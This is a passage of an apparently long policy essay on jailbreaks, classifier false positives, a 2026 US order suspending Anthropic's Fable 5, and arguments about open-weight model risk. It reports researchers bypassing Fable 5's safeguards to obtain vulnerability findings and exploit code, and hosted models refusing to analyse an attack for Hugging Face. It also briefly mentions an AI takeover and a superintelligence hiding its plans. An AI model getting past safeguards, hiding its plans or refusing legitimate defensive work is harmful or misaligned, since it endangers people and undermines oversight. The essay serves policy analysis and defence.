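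Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which get one specific thing out of a model, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after thousands of hours, but the company expects someone eventually will. That seems realistic. The Singapore agenda describes a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It nevertheless concludes that developers have greatly increased the effort an attacker needs.

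Imperfect safeguards are still worth having as long as few attackers would succeed without them, but they block many harmless requests by mistake. To use invented figures, if one request in a million is dangerous and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of harmless requests, it blocks about 10,000 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Fable 5 made these mistakes less disruptive by passing blocked requests to an older, less capable model.

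### How obedience helps the wrong person

Alignment tuning may even help malicious users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument in *Misalignment or misuse?* about artificial general intelligence, by which they mean future AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of thinking. Such a system might seize power if it has goals of its own. But if it reliably does what people want, someone can use it to dominate or kill others. A malicious person can't carry out a complicated plan with an AI that nobody can direct, so work that prevents an AI takeover may make this misuse more likely.

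They don't think this is true by definition, because it depends on whose goals the system serves. If a system served everyone who could be harmed, there would be nobody left to victimise. But a system that serves only its user, which is close to what Zuckerberg wants from AI agents, takes other people into account only if the user does.

The argument therefore depends on what the techniques do in practice. Companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training in helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to poisoners as well as to legitimate users, and only the training in harmlessness works against the poisoners. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a model with little training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even without training to refuse. Anyone who has a model's weights can also use the same techniques to retrain it for their own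 purposes. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, in which one model trains another according to written principles, admitted that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Someone who makes a model unrestricted by removing its refusals still keeps the helpfulness it gained from tuning, and OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss suggest that the model loses hardly any ability. A tuned open-weight model can therefore be more convenient for an attacker than the base model it came from. The difference is probably small in practice, since an attacker could train the base model to be helpful.

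Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative. They examined only a few techniques, and they expect the tradeoff to be milder for today's models. A very capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might succeed, although they doubt that many customers want an assistant that resists them. The argument is a reason to add measures that reduce both dangers, such as outside risk assessments and customer identity checks. It is not a reason to stop aligning models, because obedience also helps defenders and everybody else.

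### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only selected partners could use. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) confirmed with an official that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

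Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. It later explained that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

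Anthropic had an interest in that result, but many independent experts agreed with it. Axios reported that by 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed a protest organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. One signatory, Katie Moussouris, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts supported ordinary defensive work. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, and objected that the government had taken the best models away from defenders while adversaries kept advancing. An executive quoted in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* said that policy binds defenders but not attackers.

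On 26 June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

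If Anthropic's tests and the experts are right, the order had almost no security benefit, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But it did hurt people who obey the law. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that the Chinese maker of GLM-5.2 launched it on 13 June and cited the ban as proof that customers can't rely on American AI, and that the company's shares rose 33%.

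The order is a poor test of restricted access in general, though, because it responded to a minor bypass and sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether they are dangerous. It also showed the main advantage of a hosted model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, which no order could have achieved with Kimi K2.7. If the bypass had been serious, the shutdown could have prevented a great deal of harm.

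### Power, refusals and other models

The speed of the shutdown also supports Howard's fear of concentrated power. One letter took away a product that Anthropic describes as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", before any court or legislature had considered it. Scott Alexander, in his August post on Astral Codex Ten, thinks open weights could decide whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk mostly about their dangers, said that spreading power and enabling safety research may be necessary for any good future with AI.

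Restricted access doesn't remove the worst user either, since that person may work for the company or the government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a model's designers can change its goals at will, and that a dictator could force them to. There are far fewer such insiders than users of a public model, but they would have the most capable version and no safeguards.

Honest users also lose help when they most need it, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse an attack on the company. A determined attacker can use another model. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so restricting the best models mainly delays attackers.

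The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. The technology companies that warned of cyberattacks in August, including Anthropic, also asked AI laboratories to give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). Anthropic already runs a programme of this kind, Project Glasswing, for selected organisations. Restricting access this way seems better than keeping everyone out, but someone has to choose who gets in. After the June order, some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. A small water company may never be chosen, or may have nobody who could use the model.

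### Testing a model before release

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei prefers compulsory safety tests to a ban on Chinese open models because he says the businesses that would obey a ban are not the ones planning attacks. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He admits that testing works only if it applies worldwide, including in China, but thinks China might agree because a biological attack would threaten it too.

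In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a similar approach with more steps between open and closed. Developers would open a model further only as they gathered credible evidence that they could control its risks. At present, one company can release, with hardly any testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the maker of GLM-5.2 helped to write, recommends stricter danger thresholds for open models because developers lose most of their other controls at release.

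The best reason for caution is that a company can publish a model's weights later but can't take them back once they are published. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it would bring benefits worth $50 billion if it is safe and do $300 billion of net damage if it is dangerous. Publishing immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300, or $15 billion. The developer could instead offer monitored access for a year, learn whether the model is dangerous, and publish it only if it is safe. If the delay reduces the benefits by a fifth, the expected value is 0.9 × 40, or $36 billion. Waiting is much better in this example, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average.

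That calculation assumes a year of monitored access would reveal the danger and nobody else would publish an equally capable model during that year. Neither is certain. Testing only the version that still refuses harmful requests can also miss the danger. When they wrote their paper, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by deliberately retraining it for harmful uses.

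Advocates of open weights can reply that compulsory testing gives governments the power that American officials used so badly in June. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set by law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The security experts disagreed about whether to regulate models at all, but they wanted any rules to include scientific evaluations and time for companies to fix problems. A law with these features would have prevented most of what went wrong with the Fable 5 order, but would be slower in an emergency.

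### Greenblatt's reasons for tolerating some deaths

Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated the Hugging Face breach, argued against fighting some dangerous releases in a 2025 essay, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that they would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he thinks killed about 30 million people. That alone would give little more than 30,000 deaths a year, so his total also depends on the possibility of much deadlier pandemics or a wave of imitators.

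At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he worries much more about AI systems taking control from humanity, which he considers about 30% likely. Open models let outside researchers study how to prevent this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He therefore thinks such releases probably prevent more deaths than they cause. Because the deaths are likely and the benefits uncertain, he wouldn't campaign for the releases, but he advises people who fear an AI takeover not to campaign against them.

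His conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks AI is. He expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people, on average. A year of open models would therefore make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that danger by one part in 16,000. If he expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be one part in 80, which is much harder to believe.

The benefit to research may also be smaller than Greenblatt assumes. One commenter found little sign that safety researchers used DeepSeek's largest open models and thought they mostly worked with small ones, which become dangerous later than large ones. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain and wrote that it would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models, which would also avoid most of the deaths.

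Greenblatt would change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research, spread and maintain themselves without human help, or help experts develop new biological weapons. Open models may already be close to giving experts that help, since they seem to have nearly caught up with Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes. For now, Greenblatt wants developers to filter virology out of the training data, which he guesses might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to push for screening of DNA orders. He thinks the benefits of both easily outweigh the downsides.

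### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable but advises their critics not to fight them yet. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but loves reacting to them, so campaigners who demanded a ban now would use up all their political influence and lose. After a first small disaster, he expects the government would "panic and ban everything". He would save pre-emptive action for threats that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it can win.

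This is reasonable advice for ordinary cybercrime. The damage follows the sum rule, so it grows visibly with the number of attacks. Banning the models a year late would allow a year of additional thefts, but that might be acceptable in order to find out whether defenders can cope.

It is much riskier for weakest-link harms, because the first successful attack may also be the largest. Alexander counts on a small AI-assisted biological attack coming first. Suppose there is one year in which that could happen, and AI doubles both the number of attacks and the share that kill anyone. Starting from the historical rate of at most nine fatal attacks in 50 years, the chance of a fatal attack that year is at most about 51%. Investigators would also have to discover that the attacker had used AI, which may be impossible if the model ran on a private computer.

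Alexander's other hope is that hacking will alarm people first. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Officials overreacted to a minor finding with the Fable 5 order, but they reversed it in less than three weeks. Nvidia responded to the much more serious breach at Hugging Face by launching an alliance of 37 members to promote open models for defence. The attacking models were closed, so an attack with an open model might provoke a different response. Still, a frightening incident doesn't necessarily lead to the policy that Alexander predicts.

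A late ban also can't recall weights, so even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban on new releases would leave every earlier copy running, including copies of the model that had just helped somebody kill. The ban would have to cover China, where developers publish most of the best open models. It could stop developers from publishing better models, and Alexander notes that people who hold an open model can use it but can't become a leading laboratory. That would limit the danger if the models already in circulation were only slightly helpful. But if the warning came at the end of the year in the example, people would already have downloaded models almost capable of guiding a catastrophic attack, and some of them could train those models further.
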